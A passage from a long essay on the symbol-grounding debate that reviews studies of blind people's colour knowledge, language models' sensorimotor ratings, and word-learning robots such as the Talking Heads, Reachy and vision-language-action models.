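Defenders of embodiment can reply that mathematics is where lacking a body should matter least. The blog post *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem* illustrates this with the rook in chess. Someone who knows where a rook starts and how it may move knows all there is to know about what "rook" means in the game, and giving the piece a Chinese name would change nothing. The rules define the concept completely, so it doesn't need to be connected to anything else. If mathematical words are like this, a system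 could master them without any grounding in the senses and still not understand "hamburger".

This is a good answer, and it is very close to what Chalmers says. A pure thinker would be best at arithmetic, logic and abstract structure, and would not grasp colours and pains. Both sides should therefore have expected machines without bodies to do well in mathematics, so the proof about matrices doesn't support one side over the other.

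The answer isn't open to every defender of embodiment, though. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have argued that, in people at least, even mathematical concepts have a sensory basis. Anyone who extends that theory to all minds can't also set mathematics aside as the exception. They would have to say that the machine's concept of a matrix isn't the real one, although it proved something about matrices that no person had. (According to Chalmers, Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts that don't depend on any sense.)

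Physics is a less clear case. Once a physicist has written down the equations, the rest is largely mathematics. One problem in Chandra and colleagues' collection concerns air or water flowing over a flat plate. A solver can simulate the flow without having felt the wind, but must first work out from the problem's wording which equations apply.

Chandra and colleagues think that calculation comes late in physics, after someone has built a theory and found a good question to ask of it. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a simpler problem when the first one proves too hard. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that people find uninteresting. *What General Intelligence Requires* offers a possible reason. A system might reason flawlessly about causes and still lack the bodily history that shapes which concepts and values a thinker forms. But Chandra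 and colleagues describe their remarks as impressions that they can't quantify. A body also seems unlikely to teach anyone which questions about black holes are interesting. Physicists learn that mainly from other physicists, so training agents more on physicists' judgements might help as much as a body would.

The larger difficulty for the special-case answer is that LLMs are good at ordinary subjects too. Schank's program needed a hand-written script to work out that the man didn't eat his burnt hamburger, whereas an LLM can deal with thousands of such stories, which have no rules like those of chess. *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, which raises this problem from within the enactivist tradition, holds that LLMs have in practice overcome the problem of commonsense knowledge. Enactivists must then say either that LLMs make sense of the world in their own right or that such competence doesn't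 need a living being's point of view. The paper recommends the first option and describes LLMs as having a new, technological form of embodiment.

Counting an LLM as embodied keeps the theory intact, but the theory then excludes little. The second option seems better. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* warns that this option would undermine the claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience, but people's thinking could depend on their lives even if a machine can match some of it by other means. Enactivists would have to give up only the prediction that no machine could do this.

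The remaining dispute is over the many words that are like neither "rook" nor "red". "Heavy", "sticky" and "crumbly" describe how things feel, which a text-only model can't know, but they also imply consequences that people constantly write about. Heavy things are hard to lift, sink into mud and break shelves. A model that had learned all these consequences would lack very little of what people use these words for.

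## How much knowledge of the physical world can be learned from text

People often write about heavy and sticky things, but how much they write doesn't show how much of their knowledge a reader could learn from it. Psychologists studied a version of this question long before LLMs existed, by testing people blind from birth. The philosopher John Locke had argued that no explanation could make such a person understand colour. If someone told her that marigolds are yellow, she might repeat it correctly while thinking that yellow was a texture.

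### What blind people know about colour

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, tested 48 college students. Sixteen had been totally blind since early infancy, sixteen had lost their sight at around 15, and sixteen could see. Each student ranked 36 cards, each naming two of nine colours, from the most similar pair to the least similar. Marmor then used a statistical method that turns such rankings into a map on which similar colours lie close together.

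The sighted students' map was a circle that ran from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet, roughly the order of the spectrum. The students blind from birth also produced a circle, but with gold and yellow swapped, and purple and violet swapped. This was unexpected, because an earlier experiment with six blind people had found only two loose clusters of warm and cool colours. But Marmor's blind students varied much more than the others. The group's map accounted for over half of the variation in the judgements of every sighted student, but of only seven of the sixteen who had never seen.

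Ten of the students blind from birth said they hadn't thought of the rainbow or anything like it, and their colour circle was as good as that of the five who had, so the students had not simply memorised the rainbow. They mostly remembered learning about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice about what to wear.

Marmor concluded that the blind participants had learned how colour words relate to one another but not which things to apply them to. If they gained their sight, they couldn't point to something red. Harnad would call this missing connection between words and things grounding, and the experiment suggests that people can learn how the words relate without it. The mistake Locke imagined also seems unlikely in practice, because Kelli, a blind four-year-old studied by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, already knew that people can perceive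 colours only with their eyes.

### What they work out about animals

Blind people might remember what others have told them about how things look, or they might infer it from other things they know. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested which matters more. They gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. If blind people mainly remember descriptions, they should agree most with sighted people about the features that are easiest to describe.

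Colour was by far the easiest to put into words. Sighted people labelled their colour piles with a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their labels for shapes were long and varied. But blind and sighted people agreed least about colour. The correlation between their sortings (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation) was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but knowing that a polar bear is a bear isn't enough to infer that it is white. Blind participants' answers fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe. Half of the blind participants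 thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Over half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too small to see easily.

The evidence against learning from descriptions is less conclusive than it looks, because colour words may not be very informative in ordinary speech. People are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green than when it is yellow. In *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that sighted people's speech does little to help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, blind people may have had to rely on inference because the descriptions they heard were poor.

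There is good evidence that blind people make inferences about colour. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes a 2021 study in which blind and sighted people agreed equally well about whether two things of the same kind would share a colour. Both groups thought that two fire engines probably would and that two pairs of trousers might not. Some blind participants said that polar bears are black, to absorb heat. A polar bear's skin is black but its fur is not, so they were wrong about the fur, but it was a sensible guess about an animal that lives in the cold.

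These people could all touch and hear, so none of them learned from language alone, and they were very far from being Chalmers's pure thinkers. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that blind people mimed objects they could handle about as often as sighted people did, but mimed animals and objects too big to handle less often. Touch therefore probably supplies a good deal of their knowledge. The studies show that a person who lacks one sense can still learn much of what she would have learned through it, but we can't assume the same of something that lacks every sense.

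### Colours and maps in language models

Language models are a more extreme test than blind people. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies from 2021 onwards in which models trained on text recovered the similarities between colours, such as that red is closer to orange than to green. Marmor found much the same knowledge in blind students.

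In their own experiment, they asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects are likely to have. Half of the 60 objects were things that people make colourful for a reason, such as a fairy tale book or fruit sweets. The other half were similar in shape but people have no such reason to make them colourful, such as an instruction manual or painkillers. All three gave higher numbers for the first kind. Blind individuals' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for sighted individuals. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals. GPT-4's correlation may be lower partly because the reference group's figures were averaged over 40 people, which smooths out odd answers, while GPT-4's were not averaged.

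GPT-4's knowledge seems to differ from that of the blind participants. It correctly gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls, which nobody could infer. In earlier work that Hauptman and colleagues cite, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. A model trained on far more text than any person reads can probably pick up many such arbitrary facts. But GPT-4 also gave far too many colours for scrapbooking tape, which suggests that it was less reliable at working out an answer. When asked to explain its estimate for instruction manuals, it began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". It had evidently learned sighted people's justifications as well as their answers.

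Researchers have also used linear probes to look for spatial knowledge inside models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's internal state, and researchers adjust the weights until the sum predicts some known fact. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites several papers that used such probes, including a 2024 paper by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that recovered coordinates in space and time from language models. A network can therefore contain something like an atlas without any direct experience of the places in it. This is not very surprising, because people write so much about which places are near which. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

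### Thousands of words on eighteen scales

Colours and maps are favourable cases, since people describe both at length. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They took existing human ratings of about 4,400 English words and asked four models from 2023 for the same ratings. Seven of the scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each sense (counting sensations from inside the body as one), and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. For "flower", a rater would rate how much people experience a flower by smelling it and how much by using their torso.

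The models at first kept replying that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much human beings do. This was a reasonable fix, but it means the experiment tests what models have learned about human experience, which someone could learn without having had that experience.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements. The researchers also tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no sign that GPT-4 fell short of this standard on the seven general scales, four of the six senses or two of the five parts of the body. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini fell short on every sense and every part of the body, and met this standard on between two and four of the general scales.

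GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had not. To estimate the effect of the images, the researchers measured how closely each scale is tied to vision in the human ratings and compared this with the newer models' improvement on that scale. The newer models improved more on the scales most closely tied to vision. The link with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

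This is suggestive, but the models differed in many other ways, and their makers had published little about how they were trained. GPT-4 also nearly closed the gap with people on taste, which can hardly be learned from pictures. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as trained only on text, which shows how uncertain outsiders are about what went into these models. Trott describes a 2018 experiment that controlled the inputs better by giving one model both text and images. The model predicted human judgements about concrete words best when it relied mainly on images, and about abstract words best when it relied mainly on text.

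### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The largest language models mostly match people's judgements of sensory qualities. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including five for sensory qualities such as colour and taste. The average correlation with people's ratings on those five scales was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.85 for GPT-5.4. Small models did far worse, and within most model families the correlation rose steeply with size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rose from slightly below zero for the smallest model to 0.70 for the largest.

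Training on images doesn't seem to explain this. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on the sensory scales, while a version of the same size built to handle images scored 0.30. The two may have differed in other parts of their training, so the gap doesn't show that images do harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs images most.

The motor gap has not closed. On self-motion, the only movement scale in the study by Chlapanis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39, GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12. Size didn't help. Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and the best score, 0.69, came from a mid-sized Gemma model. A single scale is a much narrower measure than the five that Xu and colleagues used, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

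Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than sights, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The ratings may also be part of the problem. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) asked people to rate 112 ambiguous words, each in four different sentences. A typical person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.64 for the senses but only about 0.5 for actions. If people disagree about how much the torso is involved in "market", a model can't be expected to match them closely. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues measured GPT-4 against the agreement between people, and it still fell short on three of the five parts of the body.

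Trott and Bergen point to another weakness of the usual ratings. Raters see each word alone, so one may think of a wooden table and another of a table of data. These differences may explain some of the apparent gap between models and people. Trott and Bergen found that GPT-4's ratings matched people's reasonably well when a sentence made the word's meaning clear.

### Knowing an association and thinking of it

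Models' answers resemble people's much less when the prompt doesn't specify which qualities to consider. In another experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues gave models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and word associations. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer feelings and other inner states. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

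Chlapanis and colleagues call this a grounding gap, but the gap is in what models include in their answers rather than in what they have learned. On the 93 words that appeared in both experiments, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and only 32% when listing. Learning from text may not be the only cause, since models that had only been pretrained were moderately closer to people than finished assistants were. An assistant that has learned to give definitions will probably answer "justice" with "law" and "fairness", even if it could describe in detail how injustice feels.

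### Borrowed grounding

All these results are hard to interpret because the text was written by people with bodies. If a model gives "thunder" a high rating for hearing, the rating may reflect what people have written about thunder. Harnad, who denies that LLMs have any grounding of their own, suggests that some of their coherence comes from constraints built into human language, which show up at a large enough scale. On his account, a high score measures how much of people's grounding is preserved in their writing. Someone who thinks direct grounding is unnecessary can accept this and reply that a learner doesn't need to sense things itself if it can get the knowledge from other people's writing.

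Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini some grounding borrowed from people by training it further on their sensory and motor ratings of English words. They then compared the pattern of similarities between words in the model's ratings with the pattern in people's. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model had gained no new sense. The model had not just memorised the ratings, because a version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on English motor ratings, from about 0.11 to 0.35. But training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped very little.

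The model may already have had most of the information and only needed to learn how people turn it into numbers, or the ratings may have taught it something new about bodies. Wu and colleagues can't tell which is true, but either way a model can score well on such scales with very little contact with the world.

### A test that could tell them apart

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes the general method of comparing a model trained only on text with one that also has grounding. If researchers can't measure a difference between the two, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the question being studied. The comparison is most useful for things nobody has written about, because the text-only model has no reports of them to learn from.

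Suppose a laboratory makes fifty objects with unfamiliar shapes and materials, and describes each one only by its measurements, density, stiffness and roughness. From these descriptions, a text-only model predicts which objects people will find alike to the touch and which will slip out of a wet hand. A second model, trained on the same text plus recordings from cameras and touch sensors, does the same task. People then handle the objects. If the text-only model predicts the results as well as the second model does, it can't be repeating what people have said about these objects, and direct sensing has added nothing to this kind of knowledge. If it does much worse, its success with familiar objects probably depended on other people's reports.

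The experiment would also need a group of people who only read the descriptions. If they did badly too, the model's failure would show that the descriptions were inadequate, not that the model was ungrounded. This matters most for sensations, because descriptions may not be enough even for people who have the relevant sense. If a chemist makes a molecule with a completely new smell, people may be unable to work out the smell from its formula, however many flowers they have smelled. The studies of blind people suggest that text-only models should do well on properties that can be inferred from other facts and badly on arbitrary ones, so a fair test would include both.

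Researchers do not seem to have run such a test yet. Even a model that passed it would have learned the word "rough" from people who had felt rough things, so Harnad could still say that its grounding was borrowed. But the model would be doing much more than repeating reports, because it could predict how unfamiliar things will feel.

Knowledge of movement is harder to test with ratings. A model might perfectly rate how much kneading dough involves the hands without having learned how hard to press, which many bakers couldn't put into words.

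## What robots have shown about learning the meaning of words

Robots are a useful source of evidence because skills such as kneading dough are hard to describe but easy to test. Researchers can give a machine a camera, a set of needs or a pair of arms, let it use these to learn words, and see what it gets right. If meaning depends on a body, such a machine should learn something about words that a machine trained only on text does not.

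### Robots that made up their own words

In the summer of 1999 the computer scientist Luc Steels and colleagues ran an experiment called the Talking Heads, in which robots built up a shared vocabulary by playing a guessing game. The robots were cameras that could turn and zoom, aimed at a white board with coloured shapes on it. The players were programs, or agents, that began with no words and no categories. Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, describe the game, which goes roughly like this:

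1. Two agents look at the same scene, and the speaker picks one shape, such as a red square.
2. The speaker finds a category that sets this shape apart from the others, such as being very red. If it has no suitable category, it makes one by dividing up one of its sensory scales.
3. The speaker transmits its best word for that category, or invents a random string of letters if it has no word.
4. The hearer guesses which shape the word describes and points its camera at it.
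5. If the guess is right, both agents strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If it is wrong, they weaken the link they used and the speaker points at the shape it meant. The hearer then guesses what the word could have meant and stores the guess.

Over four months the agents played 400,000 games, while their number grew to almost 2,000. They created 8,000 words, but the vocabulary in regular use shrank to about a hundred, for things like up, left, red, green and large. Some words had no short English equivalent. "Malewina", for example, could mean something like "high up, far to the left and not very red". (Visitors to the project's website could also teach words to the agents, so people had some influence on the vocabulary.)

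This is close to a working version of what Harnad proposed in 1990, in which words are attached to detectors that a system forms because it needs to tell things apart. It also shows how a word can become less ambiguous. For a long time "bozopite" meant both "large in area" and "wide", because large shapes are usually wide. After the agents met enough tall, narrow shapes, the word kept only one of these meanings, whereas the frog's signal for a fly was never tested in this way.

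Steels and colleagues gave the agents the rules of the game, a willingness to cooperate, similar senses, the ability to divide an image into objects, and perfect recognition of one another's words. So the experiment shows how a group can agree on words once its members can perceive objects and are trying to coordinate, but it doesn't explain where the motivation to coordinate comes from.

Pointing was essential at the start. When a camera slipped out of alignment and pointed at the wrong shapes, the errors destroyed the vocabulary the agents had built. Steels and colleagues then varied the reliability of pointing in a simulation with 20 agents. No shared vocabulary formed while pointing was very unreliable. One formed when pointing improved, and it survived when the researchers made pointing unreliable again. This suggests that a community needs contact with the world to establish a language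 but needs it less to keep using one. LLMs learned languages that people had already established, which would help explain their fluency. But the agents in the simulation had all learned their words while pointing worked, so the result doesn't show that a newcomer could learn the words without working pointing.

The agents also had no bodies of their own. They travelled over the internet between cameras in Paris, Brussels, Tokyo and other cities, and used whichever camera was there. Their word for "red" still picked out red things, so a borrowed camera was enough for words like "red" and "left", at least. This counts against Incao and colleagues' claim that a body is not something an agent can put on and take off.

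### Words for hunger and thirst

Nothing in the guessing game was good or bad for the agents apart from winning. Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero (2022), in *The Role of the Caregiver's Responsiveness in Affect-Grounded Language Learning*, tried to tie words to needs instead. They used a simulated version of Reachy, a humanoid robot with arms and a pair of antennae, and gave it three internal variables called hunger, thirst and curiosity. Each one falls over time until the robot gets the right object. The robot's motivation to satisfy a need is

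*m* = *d* + *d* × *s*

where *d* is the distance of the variable from its ideal level and *s* is how strongly the robot perceives something that would help. If *d* is 0.4 for thirst and there is no drink in sight, *m* is 0.4. If a drink comes into view and *s* is 0.5, *m* rises to 0.6. A robot with no deficit is unaffected by the drink.

When one need outweighs the others, the robot produces one of ten two-syllable words, made from syllables common in the babbling of eight-month-old babies. A caregiver who can't see the variables hands it an object. If the object satisfies the need, the robot makes a happy gesture and the word gets a reward of 1 for that need. Otherwise, the robot shows frustration and the word gets −1. After about 75 exchanges, the robot reliably got what it needed, having settled on "maba" for hunger, "waba" for thirst and "babe" for curiosity. It learned faster and more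 steadily when the caregiver took account of its words and how its needs were changing.

Human caregivers found this harder. Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues tried the set-up with six adults in *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition* (2023), and no group had reached a fully reliable code after 12 to 16 exchanges. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) was a larger study, with 28 participants and only three words. In one condition the robot made a different gesture for each need the person satisfied, and in another it chose among the same gestures at random.

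The average reward shows how often people chose the right object, because a right choice scored 1 and a wrong one −1. In the last eight of 25 attempts, people were right about 74% of the time when the robot used distinctive gestures and 59% when it used random ones. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. When the robot also tried out a random word one time in ten, people were right 65% of the time with distinctive gestures and 63% with random ones. Several participants complained that "bada" and "paba" sounded too similar.

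These robots go a step beyond the Chinese room with a blood-sugar monitor. There, somebody had written the rule that connected a low reading with a certain character. Nobody told Reachy which word to use for hunger, and the robot and the caregiver worked it out between them. But it is unclear what "maba" means. It could be "I'm hungry", "cookie" or "give me that", since all of these fit everything the robot does with the word. (A baby's first word for milk may be just as unclear.)

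The robot's hunger is also not real hunger. Chen and Chen (2026) point out in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* that the robot can act just as well when its variables run down. If the researchers had connected the hunger variable to a real battery, so that the robot stopped permanently when nobody understood it, the robot would have had something to lose, but it would have learned its three words by the same procedure and probably at the same speed. So whatever real stakes add, this experiment gives no reason to think that they are necessary for attaching a word to a need.

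### What a child sees

Reachy's world contained three objects, while a child has to learn words in a cluttered house where people talk about things that aren't there. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked how much a simple learner could pick up under those conditions. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

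The model had one network for images and another for words. Training made their outputs more alike for frames and utterances that occurred together, and less alike for those that didn't. Vong and colleagues then gave the model a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would give 25%. On 22 concepts, with frames from the child's own videos, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time. A version trained on utterances paired with the wrong frames scored 26.7%, so the original model had learned from what people said when particular things were in view. The original model scored 34.7% on 64 concepts shown in photographs of unfamiliar objects on a white background.

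The model mistakenly connected "hand" with sand, because adults mostly said "hand" when the child was playing in sand. A child can also learn what her hand is by feeling it and moving it. Vong and colleagues also note that the model had no body but benefited from the child's, because she had decided where to go and what to look at.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, extended the work to three children, with about seven times as much data. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They separated learning to link words to images from learning to see. Some of their models used a vision network already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet, and others used one trained only on the children's videos.

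The best model with internet-trained vision chose the right picture 81.6% of the time in a test of 60 common objects. Models with vision trained on children's own videos did far worse, though they also beat chance when they had plenty of data. The internet-trained networks did better on frames from the children's videos too, so the gap wasn't only because the test photographs looked like internet images.

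That result is some evidence against the idea that a child's-eye view is the best starting point, since the better vision came from photographs that no single creature could have seen. But people took those photographs, usually with the object in the middle and in focus, so they involved human help too. Children evidently learn to see well from their own experience, perhaps with help from what evolution built into the visual system. The experiment suggests that learning to see well is the hard part, and that attaching words is fairly easy after that.

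Most of the talk was of little use to the models. Frank and colleagues used an AI model to rate the utterances, and it rated only about 10% as referring to something visible in the frame, though their check against human ratings suggests that the true figure was nearer 16%. A model trained on that 10% alone scored 88.8%, better than one trained on everything. Toddlers are good at telling what a speaker is attending to, which must help them find the useful utterances. Pointing helped the Talking Heads in the same way. This is perhaps the best evidence in these studies that social interaction helps to ground words, though here it does so by helping the learner pick out which moments to learn from.

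### From an instruction to a movement

Engineers who want a capable robot now usually start with a network that has already learned from text and images on the web, so the robot seldom has to learn words from scratch. They then train the network further on recordings of robots at work, which people typically make by steering a robot by remote control. The resulting network is called a vision-language-action model.

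The network takes in the latest camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". It outputs numbers that specify the robot's next few movements, such as how far each joint should turn. The robot makes those movements, the cameras take new images, and the process repeats. In the basic form of training, an algorithm compares the network's movements with those of the human operator and adjusts the network's weights so that its movements become more like the operator's.

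A robot model trained by imitation learns to predict what a person's hands did next, much as an LLM in pretraining learns to predict what a person wrote next. Sutton's objection to LLMs applies to both, because neither kind of training shows the model whether its own choice would have worked.

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, announced π*0.6, a model that also uses reinforcement learning to raise its success rate on real tasks. This training comes closer to what Sutton wants. It also supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, since the network's internal states then persist partly because they helped a robot do something.

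### An air fryer and a sweet potato

Until recently, researchers mostly tested such models in rooms much like those where they had recorded the training data. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π0.5 as a model that could work in new places, though it admitted the model was far from perfect. A year later, the company's *π0.7* (2026) reported that a newer model could also do new tasks and follow unfamiliar commands, and described "the first signs" of an ability to recombine skills from different tasks.

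In one test, a Physical Intelligence model folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms. The company had recordings of other robots folding, but none of those arms doing so. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization*, the model succeeded 80% of the time, matching experienced human operators who tried the same task using those arms for the first time.

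Incao and colleagues observe that a four-legged robot has to open a door quite differently from a humanoid one, and they complain that researchers pay too little attention to such differences. But if a network that learned to fold shirts with some arms can do it with different ones, it must have learned something about shirts as well as arms, which is more general than a sequence of joint angles. The transfer was between machines with arms, though, and folding would be much harder to transfer to a robot with four legs and no hands.

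In another test, the model loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. The website Live in the Future reports that only two recordings in the training data included an air fryer. In one, a robot pushed it shut, and in the other, a robot put a plastic bottle inside.

The air fryer case gives only a rough idea of how much of a robot's knowledge of words comes from the web. Two recordings can't have taught the model much about what an air fryer looks like from different angles or how it resembles other appliances. It must have learned most of that from the images and text it was trained on earlier, or from recordings of other appliances with drawers and doors. It probably learned how to pull and push from the robot data. To find out how much each source contributed, researchers would have to train the same network with and without the web data.

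In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain*, a researcher on the project describes an early air fryer experiment that succeeded only 5% of the time. After she and her colleagues spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, the rate rose to 95%. She blamed the early failures on the team's poor prompt writing.

I would be easy to treat this as a detail of engineering, but it helps to locate the failure.

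The arms, the network and the kitchen were the same at 5% success as at 95%, so the model could already make the movements it needed. It lacked a reliable connection between the original words and those movements. A person who understood the request wouldn't normally need half an hour of rephrasing, although a new employee might if the manager's instructions were vague.

By October 2026 Physical Intelligence was offering its latest models to other firms, which could adapt them to their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers still have to upload data and train the model further for each use, although the company says its latest model needs less data than before.

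### Language first and movement afterwards

Children move, grasp and look around for about a year before they say much, whereas these robots learn from text and images before they learn to move. This difference in order creates a difficulty for both sides of the debate.

Robots that learn language before movement work well enough to pose a problem for defenders of embodiment. A vision-language-action model comes close to what Harnad ruled out when he said that grounding must start with the senses, though it isn't a pure case because it usually learns from images along with text. Yet when someone asks for the sweet potato, a robot controlled by such a model can pick it up. Harnad can reply that his standard is the robotic Turing test, and that a robot that fails one in five attempts to fold a T-shirt is nowhere near passing it. That is true, but it doesn't support his claim about the order,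 and nothing in these results suggests that the robots would have done better by learning to use their arms first.

Incao and colleagues reply differently, arguing that an LLM gains no meaning from moving a robot like a puppet. This objection fits a system in which a finished language model picks from a list of ready-made skills better than it fits π0.7, where training on movements changes the network itself. Even in π0.7, though, that training comes late and contributes only a small share of what the network knows.

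Robots also pose a problem for people who think text is enough. LLMs have been able to explain in detail how to use an air fryer for years, but that knowledge alone didn't enable any robot to load one. Engineers had to add recordings of movement, and they still do for each new use. Defenders of text can say that the robots lacked skill, not understanding, just as someone with paralysed hands can understand a recipe. That seems right for "air fryer". It is less convincing for "press firmly but don't crush it", because how hard to press is a large part of what the instruction means.

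### Whether moving teaches a model about words

If a body contributes to meaning, training a model to control a robot should improve its grasp of language, or at least of physical words like "heavy" and "slippery". A model's success at folding shirts doesn't show that its language has improved, because it might get better at moving without improving at anything else.

Training a model to control a robot might even worsen its knowledge of words. In May 2025 Physical Intelligence announced a training method designed to "maintain internet-scale knowledge" in vision-language-action models, which suggests that robot training tends to damage what a network has learned from the web. The theory of embodiment would not lead one to expect such damage. But it is little evidence about bodies in particular, because the same kind of damage happens whenever a network trains on narrow new data.

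Frank and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, though it tested vision rather than movement. They trained a simple text-only model on the same utterances as their vision-based model, and checked how well each matched adults' judgements of which nouns are related. The text-only model did better, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.31. But the vision-based model's similarities between nouns still predicted people's judgements after the researchers controlled for the text-only model's. So vision added information about meaning, but less than how often words occur together.

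The same approach would work for movement. Researchers could train one copy of a network on robot videos together with the robots' movements, and a second copy on the videos alone. They could then ask both copies whether a full cup will tip or a wet plate will slip. If the first copy did better, that would show it had learned something about the world from acting that it had not learned from watching.

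### Whether the order of learning matters

In *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025) think that adding cameras and arms will not be enough if models go on learning as they do now. People build complex concepts on simpler ones in a fairly regular progression, whereas developers usually train models on vast amounts of data in random order. Farkaš and colleagues argue that this prevents models from building up deep, grounded knowledge. They want models to learn from continuous sensory experience while pursuing goals in real environments.

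The order of training data matters to networks, but the available evidence doesn't favour the order in which a child experiences events. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Norman, Lake, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on head-camera video in a single pass, in the order the events happened, with a store of earlier material to revisit. It learned words better than other methods that process the video as a stream, and came much closer to a model that went through shuffled data many times. The shuffled model still did best, so the child's order of events was a handicap for this network, though good engineering could reduce it.

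Farkaš and colleagues could fairly answer that chronological order isn't the same as going from simple to complex. A toddler's surroundings don't become more complex each month, but the toddler develops, and the comparison with children supports Farkaš and colleagues on this point. One-year-olds have been awake for longer than all of Frank and colleagues' videos combined, yet they recognise few of the test words. They improve very quickly during their second year, whereas the models begin learning from the first few hours and then improve more gradually. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's memory, attention and social skills mature in the meantime, and conclude that grounding alone doesn't produce the acceleration.

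Human development does seem to involve something that current training leaves out, but it doesn't follow that training produces shallower understanding. Two people can learn arithmetic from different textbooks, in a different order, and end up equally good at it. If depth of understanding depends on what a system can do, Farkaš and colleagues need examples of tasks that a model trained from simple to complex gets right and a model trained in random order gets wrong.

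The air fryer task may be a modest example of building a complex skill from simple steps. π0.7 did well when someone talked it through the task one step at a time, and The Decoder reports that developers can use such coaching sessions to train a higher-level part of the system, which then does the whole task unaided. This progression takes place in language, after the model has learned from the web.

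## What artificial agents do when they must earn their own upkeep

Robots that fold shirts run on electricity that somebody else pays for, and they keep running no matter how badly they fold. Researchers have also built agents that stop when their energy, money or health runs out. These agents provide evidence about what changes when whether an agent keeps running depends on what it does, though they don't settle whether needs give things meaning.

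### Working and recharging

A robot that supports itself must divide its time between doing the work its owner wants, which drains its battery, and recharging. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, described this as a cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. If the robot has to pay for its electricity, it uses energy to earn money and then spends that money on refuelling.

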